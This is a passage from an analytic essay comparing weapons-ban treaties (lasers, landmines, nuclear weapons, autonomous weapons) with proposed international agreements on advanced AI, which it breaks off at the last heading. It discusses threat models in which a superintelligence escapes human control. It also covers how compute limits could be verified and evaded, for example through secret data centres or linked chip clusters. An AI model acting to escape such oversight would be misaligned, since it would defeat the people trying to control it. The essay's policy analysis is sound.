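CCW members did worse with antipersonnel mines, which explode when someone steps on or touches them. Mines can stay live for decades after a war, and in the mid-1990s the ICRC estimated that they were killing or injuring about 2,000 people a month, mostly civilians. A coalition of charities had been campaigning for a complete ban since 1992, but in May 1996 the CCW's members agreed only on restrictions, such as a rule that mines outside marked areas must destroy themselves after a set time.

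In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited any government that wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines to come to Ottawa by the end of 1997 and sign one. The governments that accepted negotiated the treaty in Oslo under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. The United States asked for an exception for its mines in Korea, and the others refused. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined.

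The treaty requires members to destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten, though they can ask for more time for clearance. It has no permanent inspectors. Governments report on themselves each year, and the campaigners publish their own survey, the Landmine Monitor. Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Recorded casualties had fallen below 4,000 a year by 2013, although the estimate from the 1990s was rough and several wars had since ended. Even the United States hardly used antipersonnel mines after 1991, which campaigners attribute to the stigma the treaty created.

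Kritski and Almeida, who defend the use of fear, argue that governance often follows when people perceive an extreme risk. The mine ban is a counterexample, because nobody thought mines could end civilisation. Campaigners relied on surgeons and survivors to describe what a mine does to a leg.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine has since shown the limits of this. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, because they feared a Russian attack and Russia had kept its mines. The treaty does not let a country leave during a war, so Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its membership. The Landmine Monitor counted more than 6,000 casualties in 2024. These governments presumably still think mines are horrible, but they had accepted the ban when an invasion seemed unlikely.

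### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

Campaigners against nuclear weapons borrowed the method. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted three conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what the weapons do to people. At the first, in Oslo, relief experts explained that no government or organisation could properly help the survivors of even one nuclear explosion in a city. Speakers at the conferences also discussed accidents, near-misses and studies that suggested a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could cause famine on other continents. The five recognised nuclear powers boycotted the first two conferences, but the United States and Britain joined more than 150 other states at the third, in Vienna.

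Austria ended the Vienna conference with a pledge to "fill the legal gap". Treaties already banned biological and chemical weapons, but not nuclear weapons, the most destructive of all. More than 120 states endorsed the pledge, and in July 2017 a UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one, with the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining.

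The treaty, which took effect in January 2021, forbids members to make, test, own, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to host another country's. It also commits them to help victims of past use and testing. A nuclear-armed state could destroy its weapons first and then join, or join with a deadline for destroying them. The treaty leaves the choice of a body to verify the destruction to later meetings. The American planners of 1946 had spent most of their effort on verification, but the states that wrote the 2017 treaty had no nuclear weapons to inspect.

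More than 70 states have joined. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has, nor has any member of NATO.

The United States, Britain and France announced on the day of the vote that they did not intend ever to join. They said the treaty was incompatible with deterrence, which they credited with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years. Other critics add that the treaty works by shaming governments, but only democracies have to listen to campaigners. If it persuaded Britain and France but not Russia, it would leave Europe with one nuclear power. Supporters have no very good answer to this serious objection beyond saying that the treaty binds everyone equally.

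Supporters reply that they expect the treaty to work slowly, by making nuclear weapons shameful so that banks stop financing them and allies hesitate to host them. As evidence they cite the G20 summit of November 2022, where leaders including Russia's representative declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible", five months after the treaty's members had condemned all nuclear threats. But Russia had been making such threats all year, so other governments had plenty of reason to object without a treaty.

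The comparison with mines is also weaker than it looks. An army without mines can use other weapons to slow an attacker, but governments with nuclear weapons think nothing else could replace them. The mine ban also had a direct effect because its members owned millions of mines, while members of the 2017 nuclear treaty had no nuclear weapons to give up when they joined. Two of them, South Africa and Kazakhstan, once had nuclear weapons on their soil but had given them up by the mid-1990s. The treaty has so far changed very little about the world's arsenals. Its supporters may be right that stigma takes decades to work, but if so, their claim can't be tested for decades.

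### Weapons that choose their own targets

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision about each attack. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes how this works. A person activates the weapon, which then compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of a target. The person may not know what it will hit, or when or where. A drone that someone flies by remote control does not count, and a weapon can be autonomous without any AI. (By this definition a landmine is a crude autonomous weapon, which attacks anything that presses hard enough.)

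Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013. Their objections resembled those to mines and lasers. They argued that software could not reliably tell a civilian from a soldier, that nobody would be clearly to blame for a mistake, and that a machine should never decide to kill a person. An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) said that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

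In July 2015 more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers, joined by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, signed an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute. It called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, and described autonomous weapons as the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. Unlike nuclear weapons, they would need no rare materials, so the signatories expected them to become cheap and common, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", if any major power built them. Terrorists and dictators would then buy them to assassinate opponents or kill members of an ethnic group.

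The signatories also wanted to protect their own field. They said that most AI researchers did not want to build weapons, and that weapons might turn the public against AI and deprive people of its benefits. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues for regulation partly because governments may restrict the movement of researchers and their work once civilian AI matters to armies. The atomic scientists had similar worries about secrecy. This self-interest does not make the warning wrong, and most people would share an interest in keeping medical AI free of military secrecy.

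### "Slaughterbots"

The institute and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a short film, *Slaughterbots*, to make the danger vivid, and Russell showed it at the CCW talks in November 2017. In the film a salesman demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face, flies at it and sets off three grams of explosive against the skull. The salesman boasts that $25 million worth of them could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use such drones to murder politicians from one party and students who have shared a political video.

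The defence analyst Paul Scharre published a rebuttal the next month. He accepted that someone could build such drones, but saw no evidence that governments planned to mass-produce them to kill civilians. He thought people would find defences, from jamming to nets, and that terrorists seldom get advanced military weapons in quantity. He added that terrorists could make simple versions from commercial parts, and that no treaty would stop them. Russell and three colleagues replied that a treaty would prevent arms companies from making the drones by the million, and that small drones would be weapons of mass destruction only in huge numbers.

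Both sides were partly right. Drones spread faster after 2017 than Scharre's argument might suggest. The war in Ukraine showed that countries can make them by the million, but also that jamming and nets quite often stop them. The film's scenario depends more on the number of drones than on their autonomy, but autonomy matters because it means each drone needs neither its own pilot nor a radio link that an enemy can jam.

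Even the attack in the film falls well short of ending civilisation. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor*, a book chapter on global catastrophic risk, calls for more study of cases in which AI intersects with weapons as destructive as nuclear ones. These cases seem the right place to look for a global catastrophe, but the film was about a different problem, and banning small drones would not solve this one.

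### What precision means

The American government has argued against a ban partly on humanitarian grounds. According to HotNews' *ONU a ratat șansa unui tratat privind ”roboții ucigași”*, it has pointed to possible benefits such as precision. A weapon that hits only what it aims at would be better for civilians than an artillery barrage, but a precise weapon can still select the wrong target.

The risk an autonomous weapon poses to civilians depends on where it is used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon recognises 99% of fighters and mistakes 1% of civilians for fighters. In a trench with 100 fighters and no civilians, it would mistake no civilians for fighters. In a town with 10 fighters and 990 civilians, it would target about 10 fighters and about 10 civilians, so about half of its victims would be civilians. Human soldiers make such mistakes too, and a fair comparison would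 need their error rates, which armies rarely measure and do not publish.

This is one reason the ICRC does not want to ban all autonomous weapons. In its paper for governments, it says the aim is to prevent the use of "the most unacceptable" ones. It would ban weapons whose effects the user cannot predict and weapons that target people, and restrict the rest, for example by limiting where and for how long they operate. Navies could keep the automatic guns that shoot down missiles approaching their ships.

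Nobody has explained convincingly how to check such rules. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can be the same aircraft with different software. Even a ban on use alone would be harder to check than the Geneva Protocol's ban on gas, because gas leaves evidence on its victims, while a drone's victim looks the same whether or not a person approved the strike. Anews notes that public information often does not establish how much a human was involved in an attack. In 2021 UN experts reported that autonomous drones might have attacked people in Libya. Five years later, according to Al-Monitor (2026), experts still knew of no confirmed case in which a fully autonomous weapon had directly targeted humans, though activists say such strikes have happened. A treaty could still influence what armies buy and how they train, but if a government denied breaking it, others would find it very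 hard to prove otherwise.

### Thirteen years of talks

CCW members agreed in November 2013 to hold informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons, starting in 2014. A formal group of government experts followed in 2017. In 2019 members accepted a set of principles, including that humans remain responsible for the use of these weapons, but they could not agree whether to negotiate a treaty.

At the review conference of December 2021 the United States and Russia led the opposition. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that Russia did not want to commit itself in advance, while the United States preferred a non-binding text that would clarify existing law. Campaigners called the CCW a dead end and wanted to negotiate a ban elsewhere, as had been done for mines. Vårt Land's *Null framgang i arbeidet for å forby drapsroboter* (2021) reported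 that some diplomats thought a ban would mean little if only countries that do not make the weapons joined it. Opponents of the nuclear treaty made the same argument, but autonomous weapons are much easier to make than nuclear ones, so a ban among countries without them would at least cover some that might soon build them.

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president asked governments to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution about the weapons, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against and 15 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Human Rights Watch also reports that India, Israel, Russia and the United States had repeatedly used the consensus rule in Geneva to block proposals for treaty negotiations.

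Guterres called for a ban again in July 2026, and he and the ICRC's president issued another joint appeal in August. The experts in Geneva had been drafting the possible contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding, and they adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. Stop Killer Robots (2026), as the campaign now calls itself, had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. In October 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution that, in the ICRC's words, called on them "to negotiate an instrument".

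The CCW's next review conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to start negotiations on rules to keep humans in control. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had asked for a binding protocol within a year. Early on Saturday 21 November, the members instead gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of a binding result.

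Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". Nakamitsu has a point, since the experts now have to write an instrument and not just list what one might contain. But Guterres's deadline will pass without a treaty, and the states that objected to binding rules in November can object again in 2028 and have given no sign of changing their minds.

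### Do apocalyptic warnings lead to bans?

*Apocalyptic imaginaries* offers a reason why bans are hard to get. CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, lists the article under the researcher Anna-Katharina Ferl and dates it to March 2026. The article examines how people talk about nuclear weapons and military AI, looking for visions of the future that contain both disaster and promise. In both debates, people describe the weapons either as catastrophic or as indispensable to a state's survival. The article finds that the debates share two ideas, which it calls exceptionalism and control. It concludes that these increasingly lead governments towards managing risks and preventing spread, and away from disarmament and preventive prohibition.

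Exceptionalism is the belief that a weapon is unlike any other, and control is the belief that people can manage it. Both might discourage a ban. If a weapon is uniquely powerful, a government will be afraid to be without it, and if careful people can control it, the sensible policy is to ensure that only they have it.

The four cases fit this up to a point.

| Weapon | What campaigners stressed | How states decided | Result |
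|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Cruelty to soldiers | Consensus | Ban on use and transfer, which the major powers joined |
| Antipersonnel mines | Harm to civilians | Majority vote | Full ban, without the United States, Russia or China |
| Nuclear weapons | Harm to victims, and global famine | Majority vote | Full ban, without any nuclear-armed state |
| Autonomous weapons | Killing without human judgment, and mass attacks | Consensus | Two more years of talks |

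Nobody considered blinding lasers or mines exceptional, and states banned both. Supporters of the nuclear treaty got a prohibition even though they talked about famine and catastrophe, but they also argued that nuclear weapons were not special and belonged with the other weapons that treaties already banned. The governments that do consider nuclear weapons special stayed out of the treaty and went on managing the risk.

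The idea that apocalyptic talk leads to risk management fits autonomous weapons less well, because the people who use the most alarming language about them want the strictest rules. Human Rights Watch writes of "existential dangers", while the United States argued for a non-binding text mostly in calm terms, citing precision and existing law. If apocalyptic talk does lead to risk management here, it may do so by convincing the governments that hear it that the weapon is too important to leave to a rival, since it has not persuaded the people who use it. Such talk also comes from outside the campaign. Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues (2025) argue that state and corporate elites increasingly make apocalyptic visions of military AI seem natural.

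Two more ordinary explanations account for the results at least as well. The first is that states refused to give up weapons they valued, however opponents described them. Blinding lasers were the only one of the four weapons that no major power much wanted to keep. The second is that the voting rules determined what kind of ban, if any, followed. A majority free to decide wrote a full ban, and the main owners stayed away. The owners kept taking part in talks where any one state could block a decision, but those talks produced either a narrow ban or none. If autonomous weapons had gone to a majority vote in 2021, a treaty would quite possibly exist by now, without the United States or Russia.

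## Treaty proposals for advanced AI, 2014–2026

Unlike the talks on autonomous weapons, which concern machines that people send to kill other people, another set of proposals concerns AI that might act against everyone, including its makers. The usual fear is loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, though some proposers worry more about a rival state or terrorists. Researchers, campaigners and companies have described at least five designs, which differ mainly because their proposers fear different events.

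### The early warnings

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than people might pursue goals incompatible with human survival, and that its makers might get only one chance to build it safely. That August the businessman Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bostrom favoured international collaboration in general terms, but neither man proposed a treaty.

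In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. If they refused, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk, but no major laboratory stopped. The institute wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, but OpenAI had not published how much computation it had used to train GPT-4, so nobody outside the company could say exactly which systems would use more.

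On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale ...". Hundreds of scientists and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The comparison with nuclear war showed how serious they thought the danger was, but the statement proposed no remedy. This probably made it easier to sign, because the signatories supported quite different ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an inspection agency, while Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, later argued for deterrence.

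### How a compute threshold works

A treaty on AI has to define which systems it covers. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, does this with compute thresholds, amounts of computation above which rules apply. The researchers would prefer to classify systems by their abilities, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict those before training.

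Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its output improves. Engineers measure the work by counting individual additions and multiplications. They commonly estimate the total as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the pieces of words in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or roughly 10²⁵ operations. A developer knows both figures beforehand and can declare the size of a run before it starts. Large runs also need thousands of specialised chips for weeks, which makes them hard to hide.

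Some governments have used thresholds for training compute to trigger duties, though not bans. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 American executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

A fixed threshold goes out of date, however, as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Systems can also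 do better by computing for longer when they answer a question, which a limit on training does not restrict.

### An inspection agency

Eight days before the extinction statement, Altman and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a short post, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought that within ten years AI might exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much work as one of the largest companies. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence because it might threaten humanity's existence.

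The agency would have authority over any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as computation. It could inspect systems, demand audits, test whether they met safety standards, and restrict how widely a company deployed them. It could track computing and electricity use to help it find these projects. Companies could begin by following such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then adopt them. Developers below the threshold would need no licence. The agency would concentrate on threats to humanity's existence and let each country decide questions such as what an AI may say.

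The three also suggested ways to coordinate the leading projects. Governments could merge them into one, or everyone could agree to limit how much AI's abilities grew each year. They gave no figure for that limit or for the threshold.

OpenAI's leaders thought it would be risky and difficult to stop superintelligence altogether. They argued that the benefits were so large, and the cost of building it was falling so steadily, that a ban would require something like a global surveillance regime and might still fail. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*, a news report on their post, quoted a line saying that the IAEA was founded "in response to the deep fears and expectations" surrounding nuclear technology. OpenAI's leaders had a similar mixture of motives. They promised "astonishing" economic growth as well as safety, and the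 agency they proposed would have let their own company carry on.

The inspectors would also have needed a standard for judging safety, but OpenAI's leaders themselves called making a superintelligence safe "an open research question". An inspector could have found a powerful system and confirmed that it was well guarded without being able to tell whether it was safe.

### A ban with inspectors

Scher and colleagues fear that a superintelligence built with methods like today's would escape human control and plausibly cause extinction. They therefore think supervising its construction would not be enough. Their fifteen-article draft, published in November 2025, would commit the parties not to develop superintelligence "by any means" and to stop anyone under their authority from doing so. A council would run the agreement with the help of a technical body. At first its only members would be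 the United States and China.

Training runs of up to 10²² operations would need no permission. To carry out a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to report it in advance, give officials access to all the code and data, and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The draft forbids runs above 10²⁴. For further training of models that existed before the agreement, the limit is 10²³.

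These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. People could keep using those models but could not train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues set the threshold low because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous and because they expect methods to improve before any agreement takes effect.

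Governments would enforce the draft's limits by tracking chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI chips, and place it in a declared facility. It would also give the technical body a register of the chips' locations, quantities and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models. Inspectors would monitor the facilities continuously, using methods such as cameras and power readings, and could rerun declared computations to check the declarations.

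The 16-chip limit is consistent with the limits on training. At optimistic but realistic efficiency, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory, which looks feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips.

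Under the MIRI draft, a party that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's approval, up to 20 times a year. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Baruch had insisted that no country should be able to veto its own punishment. To compensate for this veto, the draft lets both countries spy independently, grants whistleblowers asylum, and gives any party the right to act alone.

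The draft also bans some research, since better methods would otherwise make the thresholds useless within a few years. Scientists could not work on making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, or on designing better AI chips. They could still research particular uses, such as diagnosing disease. Officials would interview researchers and track their jobs. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, which is few enough to watch. But they say a few people with ordinary computers might develop an entirely different kind of AI, and would be much harder to find. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

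If a country set out to build superintelligence anyway, the others would normally begin with trade restrictions and sanctions. As a last resort they could use sabotage or military force against the project, and the parties agree in advance not to regard this as aggression. A nuclear-armed country seems unlikely to honor that agreement if it were attacked on its own soil.

In return, the parties would keep the AI they already have and gain time, possibly decades, to learn how to build superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues concede that no government is ready to sign. They sketch six stages. In the first two, the parties would issue joint declarations, exchange information and give notice of large training runs.

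### The campaign for a ban

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 also called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, but did not set out how to enforce it. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported building it. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

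Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in Persuasion in June 2026 for a ban on superintelligence. He wrote that governments assume people control the most dangerous weapons, but a superintelligence would pursue its own aims. He also argued that developers do not understand how their present systems work, and that even if one scientist found a way to control a superintelligence, another company or country could rush to build one without it.

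Miotti thinks governments could enforce a ban on superintelligence because advanced AI requires so much industrial infrastructure. TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, and the largest data centres use as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. Miotti wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and organise an international ban under a "trust but verify" regime, with export controls and sanctions against anyone who tries to build it. He considers this urgent because the necessary equipment could become too small to monitor within a few years.

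Miotti is right about the large data centres, but a satellite image cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions, which is why the MIRI draft requires on-site inspectors. He is less convincing when he replies to people who think an agreement is impossible. He says that people had the same doubts about nuclear non-proliferation, and that nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Non-proliferation can explain only part of that record, since the countries that had the bomb were also deterring each other. Miotti also claims that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, developing superintelligence. That holds for a government that shares his view of the danger, but one that thinks the risk is small could still hope to gain from developing it first.

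### One training run under two regimes

Suppose a company wants to do the run of 10²⁵ operations described above. At the same efficiency as before, 2,000 H100s would need about two months. OpenAI's leaders named no threshold, so suppose also that the agency they proposed uses the MIRI draft's threshold of 10²⁴ operations and has all the powers they listed.

| | MIRI draft | Inspection-only agency |
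|---|---|---|
| Declared | The 2,000 chips, with their location and serial numbers, whatever the company uses them for | The planned run and the computing power and electricity it will use |
| Checked | That the chips are only running existing models or doing other permitted work | The company's security and safety standards, and later the finished model |
| Forbidden | The run itself, which is ten times over the limit | Nothing in advance, but the agency can restrict the model's deployment |
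| If the company goes ahead regardless | Its government must stop the run and report it, or face sanctions and possibly force | OpenAI's leaders did not say |

The draft would let the technical body make exceptions for larger runs, for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars, unless the United States or China vetoed them. An American company could legally carry out a run of 10²³ operations, but only with a Chinese inspector's signature. The inspection-only agency would have no authority over a run that small. If it used the American reporting threshold of 10²⁶, it would not inspect the run of 10²⁵ either.

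A company could obey the inspection-only agency, declaring everything and passing every test, and still produce a dangerous model. The MIRI draft is more vulnerable to cheating. A single unregistered cluster of 16 chips would need 20 years for this run, but 20 linked clusters could in principle finish it in one year. The draft therefore forbids linking small clusters and restricts research on training across scattered chips. Someone could also build a secret data centre. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000 chips but are unsure about one with 1,000, so a site with 2,000 might escape notice.

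### Deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that one country will use AI to dominate the rest, that terrorists will use it to make biological weapons or attack power grids, and that people will lose control of it. Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data.

The main proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues deals with a country that races to build superintelligence. If the country succeeds and keeps control of the superintelligence, its rivals will be at its mercy, and if it loses control, everyone will be in danger. Its rivals have a reason to stop the project in either case, so they are expected to threaten sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes relations between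 the leading AI powers.

Some understandings between governments would make this standoff safer, though it does not need a treaty. Governments could explain in advance how they would respond to a threatening project and keep large data centres away from cities. They could also agree not to fortify the data centres, which would leave them open to attack, as the ABM Treaty left both sides open to retaliation. Inspections could show that a data centre served only ordinary customers, so nobody had reason to attack it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory. They also propose non-proliferation to guard against terrorists, with governments tracking AI chips as they track uranium. Countries could meanwhile go on using AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces.

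Hendrycks and colleagues also describe how fear of a rival can overcome fear of the technology. Before the first atomic test, they write, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They want governments to stay close to that standard with AI. But they expect that a government that thought it was about to fall behind might accept a more than 10% risk of losing control.

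"Superintelligence Strategy", published in March 2025, rejects a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the very abilities that would trigger it, and because without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing to develop AI and would do the same. At the time, this was a fair criticism of the pause letter. It applies less well to the MIRI draft, which came eight months later and provides for both verification and the threat of force.

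The MIRI draft has one clear advantage over deterrence, because it sets a limit that everyone knows beforehand. Under deterrence, each government decides for itself when a rival's project has become intolerable. The training run that leads to superintelligence may look much like the runs before it, so a government could attack a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one. Clearer warnings and inspections would help, but governments still would not know where the danger begins.

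### A shared laboratory

Some people fear the race itself, because competing developers may cut corners that a single developer would not. In October 2023, Miotti, Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else and share the benefits among themselves.

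Similar plans are often called "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's members share its costs and publish its results, but other laboratories can do physics too. An AI laboratory with a monopoly would be closer to the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946. It would also need much the same verification as a ban, since its members would have to check that nobody else was training large models.

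ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* (2024) argues that countries might gain from an international organisation that funded and promoted safe uses of AI, which would give every signatory a stake in how fast the technology advanced. ControlAI blames the failure of the Baruch Plan on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, but calls the loss of power involved "largely symbolic", a description Stalin would hardly have accepted.

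ControlAI also wants to build trust the way SALT did, and suggests shared code and outside audits as equivalents. But under SALT each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite without permission, whereas auditors need the party being audited to give them access.

A single laboratory would also be harder to protect than the plants of 1946. The American consultants wanted to spread those plants among rival countries, but the government that hosted a single AI laboratory could seize everything at once. A thief could also copy a finished model, but not a uranium plant. Scher and colleagues nevertheless suggest that governments might lift the ban once there was such a project, run cautiously and monitored globally, to take over the work.

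### Modest measures and "anticipatory arms control"

Several arms-control specialists have asked for much less. Anna Péczeli, who works at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, worries mainly that new technologies will lead to nuclear war through a misunderstanding (*Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, 2024). For example, a country that found intruders in the computers controlling its nuclear weapons might launch the weapons early, for fear of losing the ability to use them. She thinks AI is mostly unsuited to formal treaties because it has so many civilian uses, limits on it are hard to verify, and governments lack the will to accept them. She would let countries compete in AI and restrain only its most dangerous uses.

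Péczeli's suggestions include a promise by governments not to launch cyber operations against each other's nuclear forces, and regular talks about what each side finds threatening. Governments would also give notice of missile tests and space launches, which others might mistake for an attack during a crisis, and have an incident channel for explaining that an AI accident was not an attack. States can agree on such measures quickly, but they can also quietly ignore them. Péczeli hopes that fear of a response in kind would discourage governments from breaking the cyber promise.

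The United States and China already made one commitment of this sort in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Nobody can verify compliance, and the agreement probably required neither government to give up anything it wanted. Péczeli would not see the lack of sacrifice as a defect, because one of her lessons from the naval treaty of 1922 is that states often agree to limits they have already chosen for themselves.

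In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue for "anticipatory arms control", or seeking restraint before militaries adopt a technology or it becomes hard to restrict. They fear that diplomats will act too late. Companies decide what to build and release, and once nuclear planners or biologists depend on a system, governments will find it much harder to limit. The existing forums are also weak. The Biological Weapons Convention has no effective verification, and Non-Proliferation Treaty members failed to agree on a final document in 2026, after negotiators had removed every reference to AI from the draft.

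Shaw and colleagues think most of the nuclear and biological danger from AI lies somewhere between the fear that it will end humanity and the fear that it will help a terrorist build a "bomb in a cave". AI might help a technically advanced country overcome the last obstacles to building a nuclear weapon, or convince a leader that he has a brief chance to strike first. They also think AI could help arms control inspectors notice changes in satellite images or prepare better questions before a visit.

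In April 2026 their institute, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, brought more than 100 people from governments, universities and AI companies to Pacific Grove, California. At the Asilomar conference there in 1975, biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering and agreed to avoid certain experiments. The organisers of the 2026 meeting later published seven principles. One is that AI developers should help anticipate risks, and another is that decisions to use nuclear weapons should stay under "meaningful human control".

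The argument for starting early is sound. Limits on anti-satellite weapons became harder to negotiate as satellites acquired more uses, and AI is acquiring uses much faster. But the principles are not specific enough. A company cannot work out from "AI must protect human survival" what it should stop doing, whereas the biologists of 1975 named experiments that they would not perform. Shaw and colleagues plan a second conference for April 2027 and hope to follow the example of the Pugwash meetings, which began six years before the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

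### Comparing the designs

| Design | Feared event | Rule | Verification | Promised benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency | An unsafe superintelligence | Large projects need to meet safety standards | Audits, tests, tracking of computation and energy | Rapid growth under supervision |
| Ban | Any superintelligence built with present methods | No large training runs and no research towards superintelligence | Chip registers, inspectors on site, spying, whistleblowers | Survival, continued use of present AI, time for research |
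| Deterrence | A rival's dominance, or its loss of control | No bid for superintelligence that rivals find intolerable | Spying, with some inspections | National strength without a dash for dominance |
| Shared laboratory | A careless race | Only the laboratory may develop advanced AI | As for a ban, outside the laboratory | Benefits shared among members |
| Modest measures | War through misunderstanding, or AI that spreads into nuclear and biological work before limits exist | Restraint in particular uses, notice and regular talks | Little or none | Fewer accidents while competition continues |

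The proposals that most restrict a country's own developers come from people who fear the technology itself, whoever builds it. Under deterrence, a government that is not trying to dominate its rivals would have to give up much less, and Péczeli's measures would hardly affect civilian AI. Both approaches are therefore easier to accept, but they would do little to stop a superintelligence if MIRI's researchers are right about the danger.

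A government could choose more than one of these designs. The first four work better if governments know where the large clusters of chips are, so a register of them would be useful even to governments that disagreed about what to do next. Some governments would still object, because an enemy could use a list of their data centres to choose targets. Soviet officials similarly worried that inspectors would find their missile bases.

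### What the designs took from nuclear treaties

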